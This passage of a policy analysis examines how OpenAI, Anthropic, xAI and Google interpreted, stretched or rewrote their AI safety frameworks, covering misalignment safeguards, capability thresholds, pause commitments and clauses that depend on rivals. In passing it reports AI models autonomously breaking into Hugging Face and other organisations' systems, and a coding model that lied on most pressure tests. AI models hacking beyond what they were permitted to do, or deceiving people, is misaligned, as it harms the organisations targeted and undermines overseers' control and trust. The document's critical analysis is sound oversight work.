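To tell whether the hospital has clarified its rule or reinterpreted it, an outsider can start with the date. If the directors published the exclusion in March and the tool crossed 5% in June, they can't have chosen the exclusion to save the tool. The reading also has to fit the text. "Urgent cases" might leave out patients whom nobody examined, but it can't leave out everyone who arrived at night. Finally, it matters whether the reading lets the hospital keep using the tool. If the directors decided that patients who leave do count,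 and suspended the tool as a result, few people would doubt their motives, even if they made the decision that same afternoon.

A reading of a rollback condition is a reinterpretation if it comes late, strains the text and spares the organisation a rollback, even if the people who adopted it were sincere. Lateness alone isn't enough, because people often notice a gap in a rule only when they first have to apply it. An organisation that finds such a gap can avoid suspicion by following the stricter reading this time and adopting the looser one for the future.

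### GPT-5.3-Codex and the safeguards against misalignment

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests.

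Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a High rating in cybersecurity calls for security controls, safeguards against misuse and safeguards against misalignment. The misalignment safeguards are for cases where the model itself acts against its developers' intentions, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems. The dispute is about these safeguards, and four passages of the framework are relevant to it.

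| Passage | Content | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cybersecurity | Requires misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy | The safeguards apply to every High model in wide internal use |
| Risks of High cybersecurity | Warns that a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine its handling of all other risks, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | The safeguards apply only to autonomous models |
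| Entry on long-range autonomy | Requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any tracked area | Either |
| Examples of misalignment safeguards | Lets OpenAI argue that a model is safe because tests show it cannot act autonomously | The safeguards apply to every High model in wide internal use |

OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Readers might think that any High model used internally needed the misalignment safeguards, but OpenAI had meant only models that also had long-range autonomy. This is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, sufficient for something as serious as a major cyberattack. OpenAI promised to clarify the requirement in future versions of the framework.

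OpenAI's argument, pieced together from the system card and its statements to the press, goes roughly like this:

1. The framework matches safeguards to risks, and it describes the danger from a misaligned model with High hacking ability as arising in conjunction with long-range autonomy.
2. OpenAI therefore needs the misalignment safeguards only for a model with both abilities.
3. GPT-5.3-Codex did not show long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed that it lacked this ability.
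4. OpenAI therefore did not need the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. Its complaint, which Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, starts from different premises:

1. The framework requires misalignment safeguards for models with High cybersecurity ability.
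2. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High.
3. OpenAI does not appear to have put those safeguards in place before it deployed the model.
4. OpenAI therefore broke its framework, and with it SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to follow their own frameworks or face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an older and weaker OpenAI model already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. And if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

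### Which side has the better argument

The Midas Project has the better case on the wording, though not an overwhelming one, because the phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the description of the risk but not in the list of required safeguards. OpenAI did not invent the phrase, which had been in the framework since April 2025, and it is plausible that the drafters intended what OpenAI says they did.

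OpenAI's reading also makes the safeguard largely redundant. The framework's entry on long-range autonomy already calls for a misalignment report when a model has both abilities, so there would have been little reason to list the cybersecurity safeguard separately if it applied only to those models. The High level for biology has no misalignment safeguard, which suggests that the drafters added one for cybersecurity on purpose.

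Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. In a Midas Project article, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler came to the same conclusion.

OpenAI's claim about the model's abilities is weaker than its claim about the wording. The company acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had to rely on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. Without a threshold, no score on such a test counts as evidence that the model is autonomous enough to trigger the safeguards.

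The other evidence in the system card is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI took the results to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". One attack, which no earlier model had completed reliably, required the model to keep control of a machine over an unreliable connection, with much trial and error. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, observed the model still making progress on hard tasks after tens of hours.

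However, the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test by the security company Irregular of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. The framework's definition of long-range autonomy is also demanding, since it includes deceiving people when an attack requires it. OpenAI's experts could reasonably have believed that the model fell short.

OpenAI used two standards of proof in the same document, which is hard to defend. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but treated it as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence that the model was autonomous. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would probably have needed the safeguards even under its own reading of the condition.

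The stricter reading wouldn't necessarily have blocked the release. The framework lets OpenAI meet the misalignment condition by showing, with evaluations, that a model can't act autonomously, but OpenAI had no evaluations good enough for that. It could also have relied on monitoring. It was already checking all internal Codex use that went through its standard tools, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that such checks would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, in which it has to show that its protections are sufficient. Its reading of the condition therefore spared it a requirement it was not ready to meet.

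The outcome is best classified as reinterpretation. OpenAI published its reading on the day of the launch. The condition also covers internal use, and staff may already have been using the model widely by then. The reading fits the text less well than the alternative, and it allowed OpenAI to go ahead. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed the reading and the limits of its monitoring, which gave critics much of the information they needed to object. But the April 2025 text still appears to be in force, without the clearer wording OpenAI promised.

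### How the complaint ended

Nobody is known to have ruled on the Midas Project's complaint. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied with the law. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face after reportedly working on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said that the model "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now" (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*).

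Newer models carried out the break-in, so it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability in February. But it makes OpenAI's defence much harder to use for those models. OpenAI was treating one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity, so OpenAI's own reading required the safeguards if that model also had long-range autonomy.

The Midas Project brought a separate complaint in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had promised in May to rate each new model's risk in four areas, including loss of control, but had published no such ratings for its major releases since. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied.

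California sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* focuses on the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. It alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies, but its title page cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. A court could therefore decide the case without deciding whether OpenAI read its framework correctly in February.

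### Thresholds that depend on judgement

An organisation can also avoid a condition, without disputing its wording, by judging that a model has not reached the threshold. Until Anthropic redefined its threshold for AI research in 2026, a model crossed it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, an ability that no benchmark measures directly.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it wrote in the system card that the model had roughly reached the scores below which automated tests could rule out the threshold. It still concluded that the model fell short of the threshold, explaining that the tests cover short tasks while a researcher also has to manage long and complicated ones. Anthropic supported this conclusion with a survey of employees who used its coding tool heavily.

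In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the model had not reached the threshold. It wrote that the model did so well on most of the automated tests that they no longer helped to rule out the threshold. None of the employees thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic contacted those whose first answers had suggested otherwise, and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

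Going back to people who may have misread a question is sensible, but a company that rechecks only the answers that point towards a threshold will correct mistakes in one direction and leave the others. Sixteen people is also a small sample. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, the result would be compatible with about one in six of their colleagues disagreeing. The sixteen were judging their own employer's product, though they knew the work better than any outsider.

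The threshold arguably called for this kind of judgement, since heavy users can notice weaknesses that short tests miss. Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold is also less suspicious because the company still wrote a report on the model's sabotage risk, which was the main extra step that crossing it would have required.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, later said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as quoted by Gallagher. Crossing certain thresholds could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors continued. Karnofsky added that he did not believe the company had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

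Both parts of his account call for some caution. He was explaining why Anthropic had dropped its binding commitments, so he had a reason to stress the pressure they created, and he was unlikely to accuse his own company of bad judgement. Still, an insider's acknowledgement of that pressure is useful evidence. It is a good reason for someone without a stake in the release to make the finding, though it doesn't show that any particular finding was wrong.

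After the Hugging Face break-in, several safety experts told Nolan that the models involved appeared to have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Reaching that level would have required OpenAI to halt development, weeks before its results on Astra.

Johnston thought a plain reading put the models over the threshold, but he acknowledged the wording left room for dispute. One part of the definition refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the break-in may not have been severe enough, for instance if the threshold requires an attack that takes deep control of an operating system. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the definition, but said it was conducting a review. Its framework sets no deadline for deciding this. A developer can therefore leave the question open while it investigates, and outsiders can't tell whether it has decided that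 a model falls below the threshold or has not yet decided.

### Deciding which models a rule covers

A numerical limit should leave less room for judgement. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that included one for MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The test establishes what a model believes by asking it neutrally, then gives it a reason to say something else. As Gallagher describes the limit, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time.

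One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding.

One could reasonably argue for exempting coding models, since people use them mostly to write software and their answers in staged conversations may reveal little about that work. But Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control of a model may be greater when it acts on a computer than when it only chats, and a model that misreports what it has done to a program could do harm. Whichever argument is better, xAI could have written the exemption into the framework a week earlier. As Gallagher describes it, the limit had no such exemption, so this is a clearer case of reinterpretation than GPT-5.3-Codex.

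xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but also places it just below the limit, so it must be the share of lies.

| Model | Share of lies on MASK | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | 50% | Released; xAI said that the limit did not apply to a coding model |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49% | 50% | Released within the limit |

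Grok 4.1 Thinking narrowly met the condition, with a lying rate of 49% against a limit of 50%. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance could easily move a score by a point or two, so this result is weak evidence that the model's true rate was below the limit. The limit was also loose, since it allowed a model to lie in almost half of the test's situations. Grok Code Fast 1 still exceeded it, and xAI released that model anyway.

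A developer can also decide that an old measurement covers a new model. Google's framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

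When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. But the framework's condition is about what an update can do, and Deep Think scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro. Part of the gain may have come from letting the model think for longer, but people misusing it can also give it more time.

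A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model, which would mean the public had used it for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor. The timing is consistent with this inference but doesn't prove it. The spokesperson also told the Midas Project that Google had run additional evaluations, which confirmed the model was safe to launch. If Google finished those before 12 February, it may have kept its commitment to test the update, but the spokesperson gave no dates or results.

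## Rewriting the condition: Anthropic's pause commitment and clauses about rivals

In September 2023 Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety procedures fell behind. It removed the promise in February 2026, and there is no public record of a pause under it. Anthropic keeps the old versions of the policy on its website, so anyone can follow the changes.

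### An exception for rivals

The 2023 policy already had a very narrow escape clause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, explain that it covered only an "extreme emergency". They cite the policy's example of a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent, when AI could help to stop it. A competitor with somewhat weaker safeguards would not have qualified.

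Anthropic broadened the clause in October 2024, and the new wording remains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate them.

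From then on, every safeguard in the policy depended in principle on what rivals did. The clause was easy to miss because it was in footnote 17, attached to a sentence about how Anthropic changes the policy. Anthropic would also have judged for itself whether a rival was dangerous enough to trigger the clause, which set no minimum for Anthropic's safeguards.

The 2024 rewrite weakened some triggers too. Under the first version, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help needed ASL-3 safeguards. In the second version, this ability became a "checkpoint" that led only to further testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that the ability alone did not justify ASL-3.

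But some revisions strengthened the policy. In 2023 Anthropic had promised only that senior staff would meet to decide whether to delete the weights of a model it could not secure. By version 2.2 it promised to delete the weights if it could not protect them to the ASL-3 standard, even with temporary measures. If it could not make a model already on sale safe enough, it would replace it with a less capable one. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

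Anthropic expected to use these powers rarely, because temporary measures would normally be enough. If several such measures were safe enough, it would choose the one that changed customers' experience least. Still, version 2.2 included a written promise to withdraw a product in stated circumstances, a commitment Anthropic had largely avoided in the 2023 text.

### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

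In its first policy, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model. The aim was to avoid having a finished model with no written standard for it, as OpenAI did when Astra's results arrived. On 31 March 2025, Anthropic recorded that it was dropping this commitment. It explained that dangerous abilities do not emerge in distinct levels, so defining each level before reaching the previous one would add needless complexity.

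The replacement had a later deadline. Anthropic would describe the safeguards for a threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached it. It would also reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

Less than two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. By then it had kept part of its original promise by publishing the capability thresholds for ASL-4, the next level up. It wrote only that it planned to add more information on the ASL-4 safeguards for weapons risks. The outcome counts as revised because the original promise no longer applied when its deadline arrived.

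The other change came on 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch. The ASL-3 security standard required Anthropic to protect its model weights against theft by outsiders and by its own employees. The earlier text exempted only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 no longer covered the employees best placed to steal a model, because it exempted every "sophisticated" insider and defined these as people who have standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

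Anthropic called this a minor revision and explained that it was worried about large numbers of people getting help with weapons from an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's refusals on any subject, was more likely to cause this than theft by one of a few employees. That is a fair point about likelihood, but one thief who published the weights could also give many people an unguarded model.

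The timing of the edit is harder to defend than the argument for it. If Anthropic could already stop such insiders, the edit made no practical difference that week. If it could not, the old text would have required it to find an equally strong temporary measure or hold the model back. Which was true is unclear from Anthropic's explanation, so the ASL-3 activation counts as enforced only with a reservation.

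### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, was a complete rewrite. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards are now industry recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
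|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model without adequate safeguards | No training or release until the safeguards exist | A duty to delay only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| A model on sale that Anthropic cannot make safe | Withdraw it and substitute a weaker one | No equivalent |
| Weights that Anthropic cannot secure | Delete them | No equivalent |
| Security against thieves backed by a state | Required at the highest AI research threshold | Recommended for the industry |
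| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Kept, whatever rivals do |

Anthropic replaced its old promises with a commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must assess the danger from the company's models and explain whether their benefits justify it. If the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must both approve the report. Anthropic can therefore go ahead with a model it considers dangerous, as long as it explains its decision publicly.

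The rewrite also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one goal, set in February 2026 with a deadline of 1 January 2027, to find jailbreaks of the company's weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people who report flaws. The company built an automated system, compared its results with those of bounties run between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. A non-binding goal can evidently lead Anthropic to do the work, at least when it wants the result anyway, but missing this one would not have required the company to hold back any model.

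Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. In version 3.1, in April, it stated that it remained free to pause even when no rule required it. Version 3.2, later that month, strengthened the policy by giving the trustees power to demand outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, lowered one part of the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons and raised another. The potential harm now has to be only comparable with that of COVID-19, not "far beyond" it. However, a model must now be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, where previously it had only to help an expert team significantly.

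Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The company must now disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report. It may limit the fully unredacted version to 200 employees; previously, all staff with regular clearance received it. Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. That sentence includes no condition that would trigger a pause, so nobody can check whether Anthropic has followed it.

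### The AI research threshold, redefined and then met

The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research changed more than any other, and Anthropic has since reached it. Such AI could make every other dangerous ability arrive sooner.

| Version | Threshold | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, lower threshold | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that it has reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level |
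| 2.2, higher threshold | Two years of progress at the average 2018–2024 pace within one year | At least ASL-4 security, designed to stop thieves backed by a state |
| 3.0 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Security research, full logs of AI development, alignment tests, better jailbreak-hunting, and outside review of published findings |
| 3.4 | Replace all of Anthropic's research staff at no more than five times the cost, or a doubled pace of progress that is probably due to automated research | The same as in 3.0 |

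On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out the lower threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it removed that threshold. The company gained little from this convenient-looking change, because it already had ASL-3 security and was already writing sabotage risk reports.

The higher threshold matters more. Anthropic had estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years of progress in one would mean roughly thousandfold growth (35 × 35). Version 3.0 kept the idea of a doubled pace but no longer required ASL-4 security if progress reached it.

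Version 3.4 made the definition more exact. The pace must be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automated research must plausibly explain much of the increase, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. Anthropic added that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. It explained that it intended the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and had found it hard to define.

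On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In the system card for its newest model, dated a day earlier, Anthropic had concluded that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns a trend. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

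METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

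The margin was so thin that the exact definition could decide the result, and Anthropic had changed the definition one week before the date METR examined. Anthropic made the change openly, listing the new threshold among the policy changes in its *Risk Report* (2026). No public evidence suggests that it made the change to stay under the threshold.

If version 2.2 had still been in force in November, Anthropic would probably have crossed its higher threshold too, since the old text also counted projected progress, although the two versions measure progress differently. Anthropic would then have needed security against state-backed thieves before it trained or deployed a model at that level. Version 3.4 instead requires research projects, logs, tests and reports. If Anthropic would have crossed the old threshold, the outcome for the pause commitment is "revised", because Anthropic had already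 removed the consequence of crossing it.

### The case for removing the promise

Anthropic mainly argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models.

Anthropic's conclusion follows only if a pause would make the remaining developer much more dangerous. Suppose two developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1.99%. If one pauses and nothing else changes, the chance falls by nearly half, to 1%. The pause would increase the overall risk only if it raised the other developer's risk above 1.99%. That could happen if a reckless company gained customers, staff and political influence from the pause. Anthropic acknowledged in February that the situation it feared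 had "not yet arisen", so this part of its case was a forecast.

The argument also fits some dangers better than others. If Claude refuses to help a terrorist, a rival's equally capable model may help instead, so Anthropic's restraint achieves little. But when Claude broke into real organisations' systems during tests in 2026, rivals' models would not necessarily have done the same. A pause removes that kind of risk whatever competitors do.

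Anthropic's conduct in November weakens the argument further, at least for short pauses. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that the company was holding back its latest model and limiting employees' use of it, after finding that its filters against misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. It might extend the delay in January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the purpose as making sure that safety measures keep up with development, which was also the purpose of the promise Anthropic had deleted nine months earlier.

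Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he also argues that responsible practices spread between companies because recruits and customers reward them. If he is right, a company that delays a model on its own can reduce the total risk by setting an example for others. The February argument largely leaves out this benefit.

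Anthropic also argues that it could not have met some of the requirements by itself. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that RAND's highest standard for protecting model weights, SL5, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Version 2.2 did not clearly require SL5. At the higher research threshold, it required at least ASL-4 security, which Williams and Freund equate with SL4, one level lower, though it warned that a higher standard might be necessary. The RAND report therefore supports Anthropic's argument about SL5, but not about the minimum that version 2.2 set.

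A pause commitment is meant for when the safeguards are not available. If a hospital cannot get its triage tool's miss rate below 5%, the directors can't call their rule flawed, because they wrote it for that situation. Anthropic can reply that a pause with no foreseeable end is different from suspending a tool. A company would be very unlikely to accept such a pause while its rivals continued, and it is more honest to admit this beforehand.

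The last argument is that triggers distort judgement when acting on them would be burdensome. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had acknowledged this. The company added that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are already available by the time such trials finish.

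Anthropic could afford to apply the ASL-3 safeguards in spite of such doubt, but at a higher level doubt might have meant stopping.

Later events are consistent with this argument. Once reaching the AI research threshold no longer threatened to stop its work, Anthropic declared within nine months that it had reached it, based on forecasts it could easily have disputed. This is only one case, and Anthropic's models also became far more capable in those months, which could explain the declaration. Anthropic could also have kept the consequence and let an outside body decide whether it applied. The trustees' new power to order an external review is a small step towards this, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision.

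### The case against

Critics reply that a condition removed before it applies never bound anyone. This is too strong for the policy as a whole, because the prospect of ASL-3 did lead Anthropic to prepare safeguards, which it applied in time. But the criticism fits the higher levels well. Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels", so it kept the promise while compliance was manageable and dropped it before compliance might have become ruinous. Advance notice is fairer than a change made on the day of the trigger, but anyone who was counting on the pause loses it either way.

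The more serious charge is that Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding. Karnofsky largely concedes this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post published the same day as the rewrite. He stresses that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if other developers did not adopt similar commitments. But he accepts that it had "been easy to get the impression" that the company was binding itself to the promise.

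A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post went further, recalling that Anthropic employees had repeatedly called the policy an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to. This is one person's memory of private conversations, but the opening sentence of version 2.2 also described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The exception for rivals appeared only in a footnote. Another commenter pointed out that Karnofsky had written the Carnegie Endowment's primer recommending if-then commitments.

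It also matters whether Anthropic gained anything from the impression. A critique on the same forum, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks how far the company benefited from people who acted on its promises. Recruitment may have been one benefit, since Amodei writes in his essay that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. He does not name the pause commitment, and nobody has shown how many people chose the company because of it. But an employee who joined for that reason in 2024 has a reasonable grievance, even though the board had the right to change the policy.

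The rewrite was fairly honest, though the way Anthropic had presented the promise over the previous two years was less so. Anthropic published the new text, gave reasons that it plainly took seriously, and did not pretend that the old rule had been met. But in its announcement it discussed at length why the old structure had failed and never mentioned the promises to pause, to withdraw a model or to delete weights. A reader had to compare the two policies, or read Karnofsky's post, to see that those promises had gone.

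Critics also fear that rivals will follow Anthropic. Williams and Freund share this concern because many developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Anthropic broadened its clause about rivals in October 2024 and OpenAI added its own in April 2025, which is consistent with imitation, but two companies facing the same competition could have had the same idea. OpenAI also partly carried out a halt for Astra six months after Anthropic removed its pause commitment, so the removal did not immediately lead OpenAI to abandon its own. The text of OpenAI's next framework will be better evidence.

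Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because without the pause commitment Anthropic is more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the Risk Reports, which also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. They thought the company had three choices: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and then invoke its escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last, and concluded that the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the new policy and how other companies reacted.

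Their verdict depends on their openly stated belief that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. If that is right, little protection disappeared in February. But holding that belief also means conceding most of the critics' case, because a promise that informed readers did not expect the company to keep was already worth little.

Williams and Freund themselves suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum spending on safety, or required the board to approve any release above a certain level of capability. It could also have promised a pause of limited length, such as six weeks for any model whose safeguards fall short, which would not have forced it to stop indefinitely while others went ahead. The delay in November shows that Anthropic can tolerate a pause of about that length, although a company may accept one delay without wanting to commit to one every time.

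### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company adjust the safeguards it requires in an area of risk if a rival develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

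| Clause | What has to happen | What follows | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe | Anthropic may loosen its restrictions | Emergencies only |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | It must acknowledge the overall risk and press for US regulation |
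| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI confirms that a rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its safeguards in that area | It must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, 2026, when it leads | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the AI research threshold | Anthropic must delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained | The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
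| Anthropic, 2026, when rivals are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor at that level can show it has contained the risk | Anthropic must match them, and delay until it does | Anthropic makes its own best estimate of rivals' safeguards |

OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's from 2024, chiefly because it sets a minimum. OpenAI can lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival, but not to the rival's level. The weakness is that OpenAI makes all the judgements itself, including whether its safeguards are still better than a competitor's, which it may know little about.

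OpenAI has not announced any use of the clause and did not rely on it for Astra. The clause requires a public acknowledgement, so the lack of one is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has not used it. OpenAI may also have had easier options, such as arguing that a rule did not apply, as it did when it released GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed misalignment safeguards. Invoking the clause would have required it to admit that it was lowering its safeguards and to produce evidence about a rival.

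### When a condition that depends on rivals is still a commitment

A promise can depend on other people's behaviour and still be a real promise. Suppose the hospital's directors agree to suspend the triage tool if it misses more than 5% of urgent cases, unless every other hospital in the city uses a tool with a higher miss rate. If all the hospitals publish their miss rates, anyone can check whether the exception applies, and some results will force the directors to suspend the tool. But if the other rates are secret and the directors estimate them, they can nearly always find a reason to keep it. The condition commits them only if it could realistically require them to do something they would rather avoid, and if outsiders could tell when it did.

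The two companies' clauses also differ in what happens when nobody knows what rivals are doing. OpenAI has to confirm the facts before it can lower its safeguards, so uncertainty keeps them in place. Under Anthropic's current policy, the company has no duty to delay unless it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about competitors, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy began with strong safeguards and allowed Anthropic to lower them, whereas the new one begins with weaker safeguards and adds to them if Anthropic leads or its rivals do more.

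Conditions like Anthropic's could still help companies cooperate. A developer that would never pause alone might pause if it knew that others would too, and a public promise to match them makes it safer for another company to pause first. But if two leading companies both adopt the clause about careful rivals, each can wait for the other to prove that its models are safe, and both can carry on indefinitely without breaking their word. That clause stops Anthropic from being the last to act, but only the clause about having a clear lead requires it to act first.

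The November 2026 finding made both clauses relevant, because they concern models past the AI research threshold. Neither seems to have required a delay. OpenAI was training models of similar strength, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that it was alone. It also lacked strong evidence that every competitor had contained the risk, since OpenAI had described full safety cases as an aspiration. In its filing, Anthropic said only that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. Anthropic could make the clauses much easier to check by stating in every Risk Report whether it thinks either applies, which rivals it considered, and what evidence it has about them.

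## How often safety frameworks weaken, and how much of the change is announced

Anthropic published a long explanation of its February 2026 rewrite but did not mention that it had dropped its promises to withdraw a model or delete weights. A September 2026 study by Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, found that developers across the industry weaken their existing commitments about three times as often as they strengthen them, and clearly identify only about a third of the changes they make.

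### How the study counted changes

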